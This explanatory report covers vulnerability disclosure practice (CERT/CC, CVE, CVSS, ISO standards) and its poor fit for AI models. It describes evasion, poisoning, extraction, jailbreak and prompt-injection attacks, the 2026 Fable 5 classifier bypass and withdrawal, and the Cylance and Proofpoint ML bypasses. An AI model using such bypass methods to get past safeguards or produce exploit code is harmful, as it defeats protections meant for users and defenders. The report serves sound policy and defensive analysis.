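# Vulnerability disclosure and exploitability standards for deployed AI models

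## How does the software industry handle vulnerabilities, and how can a model be attacked?

Vulnerability disclosure means reporting a security weakness to the people who can fix it, then telling the people it puts at risk. Software companies, researchers and governments have developed shared rules for it since the late 1980s. They broadly agree on how to report weaknesses, give them standard names and rate them, and on when to publish them. Developers of machine-learning models, the programs behind chat assistants, spam filters and face recognition, have adopted some of these rules but have no equivalents for others.

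In this report, a flaw is any condition or behaviour of an AI system that allows a breach of its safety, security or use policy. A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can exploit. An incident is a real event in which a flaw led to harm, loss or a policy violation. Coordinated disclosure means reporting a flaw privately to those who can fix it and publishing it after they have had time to do so. The embargo is the agreed period between the report and publication, during which the flaw is kept private.

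### One bug from discovery to installation

Suppose a fictional company, Harrow, sells Tidebook, a program that village halls run on their own web servers to take bookings. One hall's treasurer changes a digit of the booking number in her browser's address bar and sees a stranger's name and telephone number. She is now the finder of a vulnerability, and if she writes to Harrow about it, she also becomes its reporter. These role names come from CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University that has mediated between finders and companies for decades. *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell*, also from CERT/CC, divides the disclosure process into discovery, reporting, validation and prioritisation, remediation, public awareness, and deployment.

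Before writing to Harrow, the treasurer looks for its vulnerability disclosure policy, a public page that tells outsiders which systems they may test, how they may test them, and where to send what they find. *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its American, Japanese, Dutch and British partners, describes what a good policy contains. It recommends that vendors let researchers test widely, but that researchers exploit a weakness only as far as needed to confirm it. The treasurer therefore stops at one stranger's record. She sends a summary, the shortest demonstration that works and an estimate of the damage. Harrow should acknowledge the report within a set time, such as two or three business days. It should use a channel separate from customer support,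 whose staff may overlook a report or leak it by accident.

An analyst at Harrow then tries to repeat the trick on a test machine. Many reports go no further than this because they are too vague to reproduce or describe a problem the vendor already knows about. The analyst can reproduce this one and the problem is new, so the analyst ranks it against the developers' other pending work.

The bug now needs an identifier from Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), the public system for numbering known software vulnerabilities. Each identifier is made up of the letters CVE, a year and a number, and is issued by an organisation called a CVE Numbering Authority. Harrow assigns the identifier itself if it is an authority, and otherwise asks another one. CERT/CC steps in when no affected vendor is an authority, or when a vendor that is one declines to act, according to CERT/CC's *Vulnerability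 Disclosure Policy*. In IT Pro's *CISA's CVE program shake-up* (2026), one security executive said that some vulnerabilities get a number almost at once and others only after weeks or months.

Spring, Galyardt and colleagues (2020) point out in *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* that the US National Vulnerability Database accepts only entries with a CVE identifier. When federal rules require agencies to patch all "known" vulnerabilities, in practice this covers only those with an identifier. Commercial scanners similarly detect which version of a program a machine runs and look up its CVE entries. The people responsible for fixing vulnerabilities can therefore easily overlook a weakness that has no identifier.

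Harrow adds a severity score. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates a vulnerability's technical seriousness from 0 to 10, using properties such as whether an attacker must first log in. CISA's catalogue of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) lists only weaknesses that attackers have already used. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a vulnerability in the next thirty days. A hall with one volunteer and forty pending updates can use all three to decide which updates to install first.

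Harrow's developers add the missing check that the person viewing a booking is allowed to see it. They search the rest of the code for the same mistake and send the patch to the treasurer, who confirms that it works. On an agreed day, Harrow publishes an advisory. CISA would like the advisory to name the affected versions, the root cause, the CVE identifier, the severity, any sign of exploitation and the remedy, and to credit the finder if she agrees. Some vendors prefer to include the fix in a routine update without announcing it. CERT/CC calls this a silent fix and warns that users are much less likely to install it.

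Finally, the halls have to install the patch. Until they do, the advisory puts them at added risk, because it shows attackers where to look. If Harrow had run Tidebook as an online service, it could have updated every customer at once, without the halls installing anything. Most commercial AI models reach their users as online services.

None of this requires a third party as long as Harrow replies to the treasurer. If it doesn't, or if the faulty code is in a component that thirty other products also use, she can turn to a coordinator such as CERT/CC or CISA. The coordinator finds the right contacts, passes on the details and tries to get all the vendors to publish on the same day.

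The growing number of vulnerability reports is straining the whole system. The CVE Program had 24 numbering authorities in 2016; Cybersecurity Dive's *CVE Program eyes automation and globalization to weather AI 'vulnpocalypse'* (2026) reports more than 530. By 18 September 2026 they had published over 67,000 identifiers for the year, and SC Media's *CISA publishes framework for improving CVE program as vulnerability counts rise* (2026) cites a forecast of about 96,000 by the end of December. AI models that find vulnerabilities account for part of the increase. They also produce credible-looking reports of bugs that do not exist, each of which someone has to check. Anyone who proposes to send model flaws through the same channels has to account for this existing load.

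### A compromise between secrecy and publication

On 2 November 1988, a program written by a Cornell graduate student began copying itself across the early internet. It slowed the network so badly that a warning from Harvard took 26 hours to reach MIT, three miles away, according to *Communications of the ACM*. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, responded by forming the Computer Emergency Response Team as a focal point for internet users' security concerns, as described in the 1997 APRICOT conference talk *The Beginning of the CERT Coordination Center*. The team became CERT/CC and has coordinated vulnerability disclosures since its first year.

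Even when there was a place to send reports, people disagreed about when to tell the public. Vendors preferred not to publicize vulnerabilities, but during the 1990s a community of hackers developed the practice of publishing them openly, known as full disclosure. *Wearing Many Hats*, by Goerzen and Coleman, traces how this practice helped the hackers gain acceptance as professional security experts.

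The case for publishing vulnerabilities rests on two claims that the security writer Bruce Schneier made in 2007 in *Full Disclosure of Security Vulnerabilities a 'Damned Good Idea'*. The first is that attackers find vulnerabilities on their own, so secrecy does not keep the knowledge from them. The second is that vendors do not spend money repairing vulnerabilities that stay secret, because these harm users far more than the company, whose main loss is bad publicity. Vendors, he says, ignored private reports, then dismissed announcements without details as "theoretical", and began to patch routinely only when researchers published full details.

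Marcus Ranum, who founded a company that made intrusion-detection software, told a security conference in July 2000 that full disclosure was creating "armies and armies of script kiddies", unskilled attackers who run other people's tools. *CERT to disclose software flaws* (Lemos, 2000) reports the speech and a case that shows why vendors were angry, in which a Bulgarian researcher had just published a flaw in Internet Explorer after giving Microsoft 24 hours. Ranum's worry and Schneier's can both be true, because publishing a flaw helps attackers who could not have found it themselves and also gets it fixed.

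CERT/CC responded by setting a deadline, which its vulnerability team leader announced to a security mailing list in *New CERT/CC Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* (Hernan, 2000). From 9 October 2000, the centre would publish every vulnerability 45 days after it was reported, whether or not a patch existed. It allowed exceptions, for example for active attacks or repairs that required a change to a technical standard, and it continued to withhold exploit code. Vendors get time to respond, but they cannot delay publication by doing nothing. In its current policy, CERT/CC defends the deadline on two grounds. Large organisations already find 45 days hard to meet, but without a dependable route to publication, finders feel driven to go public on their own to force the vendor to act.

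This fits Schneier's view that private reporting works only while publication remains a credible threat. Both accounts rest on practitioners' experience rather than measurement, but they come from people with different positions in the dispute. The compromise also depends on the finder, who can end an embargo on deciding it is no longer worth keeping. *Binding Operational Directive 20-01*, in which CISA requires US civilian agencies to publish disclosure policies, reminds them that anyone who holds information about a vulnerability can publish it at any time.

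### What the two ISO standards ask of a vendor

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) have codified this practice in two standards meant to be used together. ISO/IEC 29147 covers disclosure, which is how a vendor communicates with outside parties about vulnerabilities, and ISO/IEC 30111 covers handling, which is what the vendor does internally between receiving a report and releasing a remedy.

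ISO (2020) expects vendors to be able to receive, acknowledge and track vulnerability reports, stay in contact with reporters, and publish advisories that let users judge their risk. Vendors also need a public policy, which must include a preferred way to contact them. ISO recommends that the policy also describe its scope and what a report should contain. Legal considerations and a disclosure timeline are optional, so a company can conform to the standard without addressing the two matters finders and vendors are most likely to disagree about.

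ISO (2019) requires vendors to have an internal policy for investigating and remedying vulnerabilities. The policy should name who is responsible at each stage, set a target schedule for remedies and include precautions against early leaks. ISO also describes a product security incident response team, a single point of contact that takes outside reports, finds the responsible department and stays in touch with the reporter. The phases of handling are preparation, receipt, verification, remedy development, release and post-release work.

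ISO wrote its disclosure standard for vendors who choose to practise disclosure, and neither it nor ISO/IEC 30111 binds a company by itself. Governments have still built on them. NIST's *Vulnerability Disclosure Guidelines* for US federal agencies, for example, are based on both. ISO confirmed the disclosure standard as current in May 2024, and by September 2025 it had listed ISO/IEC 30111 for revision.

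### The model and the system around it

Harrow now adds a chat assistant to Tidebook so people can ask when the hall is free. Harrow rents the model from an AI developer, writes instructions for it, puts a filter in front of it to catch abusive messages, and gives it a tool for looking up bookings. The assistant that the hall's visitors call "the AI" therefore has at least four parts, and two companies control them.

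*Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Spring and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes the model from the AI system. The model is only the very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that training produces. The AI system is everything that works together with those numbers, including the software that prepares the input, any fixed rules and the hardware.

Much of the system is ordinary software, and the ordinary process suits it. If the lookup tool reveals a stranger's booking because Harrow forgot a check, the treasurer can report it as before. The process also works for the programming libraries beneath the model. Spring and colleagues mention a memory error in TensorFlow, a widely used machine-learning library, which received a CVE identifier without difficulty. The process has trouble when the cause lies in the weights, or in how the model and the other parts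 interact.

### Six ways to attack a deployed model

Evasion is the oldest of these attacks. The attacker changes an input so that a classifier, a model that sorts things into categories, puts it in the wrong one. For example, an advertiser might misspell "discount" in ever stranger ways until the hall's spam filter lets the message through. In a more serious case, the firm Skylight Cyber found a way past Cylance's malware detector. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) reports that CERT/CC published a note about the finding, but that it never received a CVE identifier.

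In model extraction, an attacker queries a model many times and uses the answers to train a copy. A rival could send thousands of photographs to an app that names garden birds, record each reply, and build a competing app from the results. An attacker can also practise evasion on the copy without the owner noticing. Researchers copied an email filter made by the security company Proofpoint, and this became the first CVE entry for an issue caused by a machine-learning model. The mitigation was to limit the information the interface revealed. Cattell and colleagues doubt that the case is a clear security matter, since building a usable copy takes many examples and their scores.

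Training data can also leak from a model. Suppose a developer trains a text model on a village's old newsletters. A user who types the first line of a recipe could then get back the rest word for word, along with the contributor's home address, without breaking into a database. Researchers have used this general method to reconstruct data that its owners meant to keep private.

Poisoning happens earlier, when an attacker tampers with the training data so that the finished model misbehaves. For example, if someone adds several hundred pictures of teapots labelled "kettle" to a public photo collection, any model later trained on it may mistake teapots for kettles. The developer discovers the damage only after release, or never discovers it.

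The remaining two attacks concern language models that follow instructions. Developers give these models safeguards, which are measures meant to stop them from giving dangerous help. They train the model to refuse certain requests, or add a classifier that screens requests and answers. A jailbreak is a way of prompting the model that gets past these safeguards. For example, a book-club assistant might be trained never to reveal how a mystery ends, but a member could keep rephrasing the question until it names the murderer. Developers fear a universal jailbreak, which works on most harmful requests in a whole domain, much more than one that works on a single question, which is only a minor problem.

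Prompt injection hides instructions in content that the model reads, so that it acts against its user or operator. For example, a village fête's web page might contain an instruction, in white text on a white background, for any AI reading the page to praise the raspberry jam. An assistant asked to summarise the page then ends its summary by recommending the jam. The user is usually the victim of a prompt injection, whereas in a jailbreak the user is the attacker. The harm depends heavily on the surrounding system, since an injection can do more damage if the assistant can send email or spend money.

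Musser and colleagues wrote that attacks on AI systems had mostly occurred in research settings. That judgement came from a July 2022 workshop, before chat assistants reached the general public, so it is not a reliable description of the present. Their analysis of how weaknesses in AI systems differ from software bugs is less dated.

### Why the software process fits models badly

Tidebook's bug worked every time, but a language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so the same prompt may defeat a safeguard on the third attempt and fail on the next twenty. An analyst who tries it once and sees a refusal has learned very little. Classifiers raise a related problem even when their output is fixed, because people expect them to make some mistakes. Cattell and colleagues argue that a report of one email missed by a spam filter helps nobody, and even thousands of missed emails may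 change little, but a report of an easy, repeatable way around the filter is valuable. They add that a developer may find certain failures unacceptable even once. Analysts therefore have to judge case by case where a failure falls between an expected mistake and an unacceptable one, which software triage seldom requires.

Once the developer accepts the report, there is no faulty line of code to correct, because the behaviour arises from the interaction of training data and training method and is spread across the weights. Retraining may be expensive, may make the model worse at its legitimate work, and may not be feasible. Security staff distinguish a fix, which removes the vulnerable code or retires the system, from a mitigation, which leaves the vulnerability in place but makes it harder to use or less harmful. For models, a mitigation is often the only option, for example a new filter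 in front of unchanged weights. Musser and colleagues infer that developers will more often keep systems online with known vulnerabilities. That calls into question the bargain of 2000, in which the embargo gave developers time to make a repair.

It can also be hard to say which product has the flaw. A CVE entry typically names the affected versions of a program, but some organisations retrain their models continually on new data, and others adapt a central model separately for many devices, so a weakness may exist in one copy but not another. Most people use commercial models through an online service that does not show when the version changes, and after the developer has intervened, the finder can no longer reproduce the problem or prove it existed. The same weights may be available in the developer's own app, through a programming interface and inside products such as Harrow's, each with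 different filters. A prompt that fails in the app may work in Tidebook, and the treasurer who notices it would not know whether to report it to Harrow or the developer.

Finally, a single flaw may affect several companies' products. This already happens in software with protocols, the agreed formats in which devices exchange data. If a protocol is unsound, every product that implements it inherits the weakness. Spring and colleagues explain that if there is no secure way to use the protocol, the CVE rules give it a single identifier, which makes clear that its designer or standards body has to provide the fix. They place algorithms one level above protocols. When researchers found weaknesses in a widely used encryption algorithm in the early 1990s, every protocol that relied on it inherited them, and so did every product that implemented those protocols. They also place the known weaknesses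 of machine-learning algorithms at this upper level. AI developers use similar methods and overlapping data, so a technique that defeats one company's safeguards may well defeat another's. But attacks sometimes fail to transfer even between versions of one model, so the only way to know is to test each product. When a flaw does transfer, no single designer or standards body is responsible for fixing it in all the models. The finder has to contact several competitors at once, any of which may publish first or fail to reply.

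## What did the withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 show?

In June 2026, after a report of a single jailbreak, the US government forced Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, one of the most capable AI models then on sale, off the market for nearly three weeks. Anthropic thought the finding was minor, while senior officials thought it was a threat to national security, and they had no agreed method for working out who was right.

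### The safeguards between Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In April, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities that the company offered it only to selected organisations. They used it to look for weaknesses in their own software under a programme named Project Glasswing. On 9 June, Anthropic released two products built on the same newer model. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went to a small number of Glasswing partners, while Fable 5 has strong safeguards and went to the general public.

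The most important of these safeguards, as Anthropic explains in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), are classifiers that look for dangerous cybersecurity tasks. Because classifiers make mistakes, Anthropic set them to also block many requests that are probably harmless. It calls this the safety margin, and made it larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. If Harrow's developers had asked Fable 5 to look for security weaknesses in Tidebook, the classifiers might have stopped them, even though the code is Harrow's own.

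A user who gets past the classifiers may therefore reach only something that Anthropic blocks out of caution, which the company calls a minor jailbreak. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one dangerous behaviour, and the most serious kind is the universal jailbreak. Anthropic had warned at launch that people would find some jailbreaks, since making any model immune is probably impossible. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) added that Anthropic's staff, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private firms had attacked the safeguards for thousands of hours without finding a universal jailbreak.

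### From Amazon's report to the shutdown

Amazon is a Glasswing partner and one of Anthropic's largest investors. Within two days of the release, Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite the safeguards, and in one case to write code showing how to exploit a vulnerability.

*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic about the finding. This was ordinary coordinated disclosure. But on 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else, and they urged him to take it to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. This account comes from two unnamed sources familiar with Amazon. Politico's *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026) cites another unnamed source, who said Amazon was answering a government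 request for feedback. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* reports that at least five other companies also called officials. Amazon said only that governments often seek its advice on security risks.

On Friday 12 June, officials asked Anthropic to take the model down. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 pm, gave the company 90 minutes and gave no details of the threat. A senior White House official told Politico that officials had begged the company for hours to work with them. Officials said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, joined three calls, asked for more time and information, and did not promise to withdraw the model. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 pm Eastern time.

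Lutnick's letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. This included the company's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone that evening. According to an unnamed US official in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), Amodei rang Lutnick when he realised what the letter meant, and Lutnick replied that a shutdown was the goal.

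Anthropic's engineers went to Washington that weekend. On 26 June Lutnick allowed a group of trusted organisations to use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June he lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

### How serious was the bypass?

Anthropic's main argument was that the bypass gave an attacker nothing new. It said on the first evening that the demonstration had turned up a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities, which other public models could find without any bypass. In its later tests, Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, all less capable than Fable 5, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tried, at least eight in all, could reproduce the demonstration of the exploit. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had an obvious interest in the result, but it named the models, so Amazon and the government could check its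 findings.

Apparently only one outside expert had read Amazon's report. Anthropic had shared it with Katie Moussouris, founder of Luta Security and a co-author of the ISO standards on vulnerability disclosure and handling. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she writes that the researchers used open-source code with known vulnerabilities and new code in which they had planted vulnerabilities. She told the Washington Examiner in *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses* (2026) that the report described no new vulnerabilities in real code. She thought the model was doing defenders' everyday work of finding bugs, fixing them and testing the fixes, and she did not consider this a bypass at all.

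More than 80 security executives and experts sided with Moussouris, signing an open letter that asked the government to lift the controls, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The letter, led by former Facebook chief security officer Alex Stamos, argued that other leading models could do the same things and that the shutdown hurt defenders more than attackers. Stamos told Axios in *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) that officials seemed alarmed by Fable 5's ability to write a proof of concept, a blueprint for code that exploits a vulnerability. He said only the Mythos models could turn one into a fully autonomous attack. The signatories knew from their own work what other models could do, but Moussouris notes that they had not read Amazon's report, so the letter adds little support for her account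 of what the report contained.

David Sacks, a presidential adviser who had earlier led the White House's work on AI, defended the controls in a post on X on 13 June. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), he argued that only Fable 5's guardrails separated a consumer product from the unrestricted hacking abilities of Mythos, which he said Anthropic itself had wanted regulated as a cyberweapon. On that view, a way around the guardrails was serious almost by definition. An unnamed White House official told Politico that the National Security Agency (NSA) had looked at Amazon's findings and that officials felt they had "proof". Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026) went further, reporting that the workaround gave access to the full cyber abilities of the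 more advanced model.

Anthropic and Moussouris both contradict that last claim, and the officials who spoke to these outlets did not describe any result that weaker models could not match. Anthropic has the better evidence about what Amazon demonstrated.

However, Sacks's argument does not depend on the demonstration. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who thought the shutdown foolish, gives a fair version of the argument in *The Once And Future Fable #3*. He writes that if a bear gets out of its cage and eats only two flowers, the problem is that it got out. On this view, the known and planted bugs in Amazon's report show only that the researchers chose easy material, not what someone else could have found with the same technique.

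### Whether Anthropic refused to act

Sacks also wrote that the administration asked Amodei to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, that Amodei refused, and that the government then acted "reluctantly". An unnamed source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios in *They screwed us* (2026) that Anthropic had at first dismissed the issue and said it would do nothing. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company never refused to resolve it.

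Anthropic clearly declined to withdraw Fable 5 at once. It kept the model online until the letter came, and argued publicly that evening that a narrow jailbreak did not justify recalling a product with hundreds of millions of users. It is much less clear whether the company also refused to repair the model, because the sources on both sides are anonymous. Anthropic complained that the government had given it only verbal evidence, but by the same evening it had reviewed a report that it believed to be the basis of the directive, which weakens the complaint.

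Anthropic and the Trump administration already distrusted each other. Earlier in the year the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over military uses of its models. Officials were also unhappy that a foreign telecommunications company they suspected of links to China had gained access to Mythos. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the NSA was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Sacks denied any connection with the Pentagon dispute, but Pete Hegseth, the Defence Secretary, made one in a post that The Irish Times quotes in *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026).

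Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, relays a report by the news site Semafor, based on unnamed sources, that officials suspected a group linked to China had already used the jailbreak. If they were right, the government was dealing with an incident as well as a vulnerability, and had much better grounds for acting quickly. But Semafor could not establish what the suspicion was based on, and an Anthropic spokesperson said that the White House had not raised Chinese access in its talks with the company about the jailbreak. In his letter, Lutnick cited only a risk that military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia would obtain the models.

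### The new classifier and its price

Anthropic addressed the problem by training a new classifier to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report. According to Anthropic, it blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and in the rest the model may give information that is not detailed enough to help an attacker. When the classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 notifies the user and passes the request to Opus 4.8. The 99% figure applies only to this technique and does not measure how well the model resists others.

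The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Moussouris had written that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour, and that any attempt would make the model worse for defenders. Anthropic did block the technique, but it made the model worse for defenders, as she had predicted. It is also doubtful that the fix hindered attackers much, because Opus 4.8, which now receives the blocked requests, was among the weaker models that found the same vulnerabilities in Anthropic's own tests.

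The government's testers came from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". But an unnamed US official told Axios that CAISI and the NSA judged Anthropic's changes inadequate and made it improve them. These accounts could both be true if the testers thought the safeguards very strong in general but still wanted this particular gap closed. However, neither account comes from CAISI, and if Anthropic's is complete, it is hard to see why the model had to stay offline for so long.

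Lutnick said he had withdrawn the controls after an evaluation of the risks the two models "now" presented. In *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026), Fox Business could not establish which changes or assurances had persuaded officials. According to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*, Anthropic agreed in exchange to look for and address security risks, help write standards for later models, and report any malicious use it found to the government.

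Anthropic's own commitments are more specific. It will give government testers early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, with Anthropic staff working alongside the testers. It will tell the government promptly about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and hand over new safeguards for independent testing. It also promised to provide staff and computing power for joint research and to work towards a voluntary industry-wide standard. Separately, it opened a programme for outside researchers to report jailbreaks of Fable 5.

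Anthropic has since relaxed the restriction at the centre of the dispute. SecurityWeek reports that a later model, Claude Opus 5, is allowed to search source code for vulnerabilities, and that Anthropic expects Opus 5's classifiers to intervene about 85% less often than Fable 5's. Anthropic then allowed the same kind of search for all users of Fable 5.1. These changes fit its claim that Amazon had reached only behaviour inside the safety margin. However, the decision to relax the restriction reflects Anthropic's own judgement, and it concerns the behaviour Amazon demonstrated, which is the part that worried Sacks least.

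### What a shared severity scale could have settled

After the shutdown, Anthropic began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners to draft a severity scale for jailbreaks. One criterion is capability gain, meaning what a jailbreak gives an attacker beyond the tools and models already available.

An agreed scale of this kind could have settled the comparison with other models. Anthropic asserted on 12 June that GPT-5.5 could do the same, but did not publish its fuller results until 30 June. If developers and the government had already agreed on a list of comparison models and a tester, the tester could have given Amazon's code samples to each model and reported the results to both sides, perhaps within a day. Shared definitions would also have helped with the telephone calls. The officials had just heard that the model was jailbroken, and Amodei tried to explain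 to them why a specific bypass was less dangerous than a universal one.

A test on samples this easy could not have settled Sacks's concern, but Mowshowitz proposes an experiment that might. Testers would take real, unpatched software in which Mythos had found a vulnerability and built an exploit, but Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 had failed to. One person would attack it using Fable 5 and the reported technique, without knowing where the vulnerability was, while others tried with the weaker models. If the person with Fable 5 did no better than the rest, the technique would have given attackers little in practice. If that person succeeded where the others failed, Sacks would have been right to worry, even though Amazon's examples were trivial.

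A scale that scores only the finder's own examples would therefore have favoured Anthropic without resolving the disagreement. To resolve it, the scale would also need an estimate of the most harm a skilled user could do with the technique, which takes longer to obtain and is easier to dispute.

### What a score could not have decided

Even if the government and Anthropic had agreed on a score for the jailbreak, they could still have disagreed about the shutdown, because the government would have had to decide how much risk to accept. An administration official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they did not pass the bar that Mythos had set, and that any model at that level would have to go through the administration. Under this rule, the power of the underlying model matters most, and a low score for one jailbreak may not affect the decision. Every model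 has jailbreaks, and Anthropic argued that if a narrow one were enough for a recall, developers could hardly release new models.

A severity score measures only what an attacker could do, so it also leaves out what defenders lose when a model is withdrawn or a classifier interrupts their debugging. It would have had little bearing on Mythos 5, which Lutnick's letter also covered. Vetted users of that model had fewer safeguards to get past, so the case for restricting it had to rest on who might obtain it.

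The question of who decides was just as unsettled. Jassy took the finding to the Treasury, the NSA checked it, the Commerce Department issued the letter, and CAISI tested the repair. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that such letters did not require review by other departments. He said the decision rested on the government's evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call", as S&P Global (2026) reported. When a member of Congress asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said CAISI was responsible for such assessments.

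The legal basis was also new. The department had long advised companies that using software remotely, without receiving the technology or source code behind it, was not an export. Its letter to Anthropic treated remote access to a model as an export, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One of Anthropic's customers sued to have the directive set aside. Anthropic agrees that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a transparent statutory process for doing so.

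Both sides also need to trust whoever applies a scale. Moussouris had strong credentials, including a seat on one of the Commerce Department's advisory committees. But Anthropic had chosen her, and according to Axios the administration regarded her as a "radical Democrat", so officials were no more likely to accept her verdict than Anthropic's.

Finally, a score does not set a deadline. Software vendors normally have 45 days under CERT/CC's policy, whereas Anthropic says it had 90 minutes to withdraw its models. A developer can meet a very short deadline with a hosted model by switching it off for everyone at once. Repairing it takes longer, and here the repair and the government's approval took until 30 June. Anthropic has since promised to begin preliminary mitigations as soon as it confirms a jailbreak of the most severe class, which covers extreme cases such as active attacks on power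 grids or banks. For a finding like Amazon's, which one side considered minor and the other urgent, someone would still have to decide whether the model stays online during the repair.

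## How were earlier flaws in deployed models disclosed?

Amazon told Anthropic about the Fable 5 bypass privately, as the finder of a software bug normally would. Some people who found earlier model flaws warned nobody. Jonathan Spring and colleagues wrote in 2020 that researchers attacking machine learning followed a "zero notification paradigm", publishing attacks without first telling the people who built or used the model. Some software researchers also do this, but most do not. Spring and his coauthor Allen Householder had seen the effects of publishing without notice at CERT/CC in 2019, when a security firm published a way to bypass a commercial malware detector.

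### Cylance's malware detector

Cylance, a BlackBerry subsidiary, sold antivirus software that used a neural network to detect malware. On 18 July 2019, Adi Ashkenazy and Shahar Zini of Skylight Cyber, a firm in Sydney, published a simple way to alter malware so that the network would usually classify it as harmless. SearchSecurity's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass* reports that the analysis, bypass and blog post took them about a week in total. Their method worked on all ten leading malware programs of May 2019 and on close to 90% of a larger sample of 384.

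The researchers did not contact BlackBerry before publishing and gave it the technical details only afterwards. Ashkenazy told SearchSecurity that they "did not consider this to be a software vulnerability". They wanted to test the idea of relying on AI alone to catch malware, and they chose Cylance because its product was well known and easy to download. There was no embargo, so Cylance learned of the flaw on the same day that attackers could read about it on the blog.

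The company replied within three days. BlackBerry (2019) denied that the bypass was universal but accepted that it was a vulnerability, and described three changes. The company added checks for tampering to the software that reads a file before the model classifies it. It strengthened the model to detect when a few features of a file counted for too much in the classification. It removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. Cylance's products updated automatically over the internet, so most customers did not have to do anything.

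CERT/CC's public note *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (1 August 2019) gives a reported success rate of about 85% for the bypass, compared with 50% in Cylance's internal tests. CERT/CC thought the difference hardly mattered, since an unsophisticated attacker could find a working bypass with little effort at either rate.

Cylance and CERT/CC had a more important disagreement about whether the repair had worked. In its statement in the note, Cylance called the vulnerability "fully remediated". CERT/CC expected the patch to stop the material Skylight had used and to make similar tricks harder to find. But it thought the features still in the model "almost certainly" left attackers enough room to evade it, and it advised customers to add other layers of detection. It based this view on neural networks in other fields, such as face recognition, and said it knew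 of no public evidence about whether the same applies to files. CERT/CC's doubt is a reasonable inference, but neither the note nor BlackBerry's post contains a test of the repaired product that could confirm it or support Cylance's assertion.

A day later, *Cylance Antivirus Vulnerability* (2019), from the US government agency CISA, pointed users to CERT/CC's note. The note lists no CVE ID, and CERT/CC left every field of the severity score blank. The page displays this as a base score of 0, which a hurried reader could mistake for a sign that the flaw was harmless. Users could find different information about the flaw's severity and repair elsewhere. Positive Technologies' *PT-2019-3396 · Cylance · Cylanceprotect* (2019) rates the same flaw 7.6, or high, and has no information about a fixed version, although BlackBerry had announced its repair. Vulners (2019) shows that FSTEC, a Russian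 state agency that keeps its own list of vulnerabilities, added an entry in October.

### Proofpoint's spam filter

That September, Will Pearce and Nick Landers gave a talk about Proofpoint's email filter at DerbyCon, an American hacker conference. The filter wrote its scores into email headers, where the researchers could collect them. They trained a copy of the model on those scores and used it to learn what sort of email the real filter would let through. They published the code in *Proofpoint Functional Extraction* (Pearce and Landers, 2019). Proofpoint's later response does not mention any private report before the talk.

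This flaw received an identifier, CVE-2019-20634, on 30 March 2020, more than six months after the code went online. The US National Vulnerability Database entry, *CVE-2019-20634 Detail* (2020), lists the product as affected "through 2019-09-08". Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) says that all versions are affected, although a cut-off date would ordinarily suggest that later versions are safe. The cut-off probably marks the publication of the attack, because the researchers created their public code repository within about a day of that date.

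The severity score changed more than the flaw's description suggests it should have. *Proofpoint Email Protection Reverse Engineering Vulnerability* (2020), a copy of the entry's history, lists each revision. On 2 April the database's analysts rated the attack as easy, with a high impact on both confidentiality and integrity, for a CVSS score of 9.1. On 24 April the entry gained a link to a response from Proofpoint. On 5 May the analysts rated the attack as difficult, with a low impact on confidentiality and none on integrity, which lowered the score to 3.7. Proofpoint's advisory also lists 3.7 as its "revised" score. The history includes no reason for the change, but the order of events suggests that the analysts accepted the company's argument.

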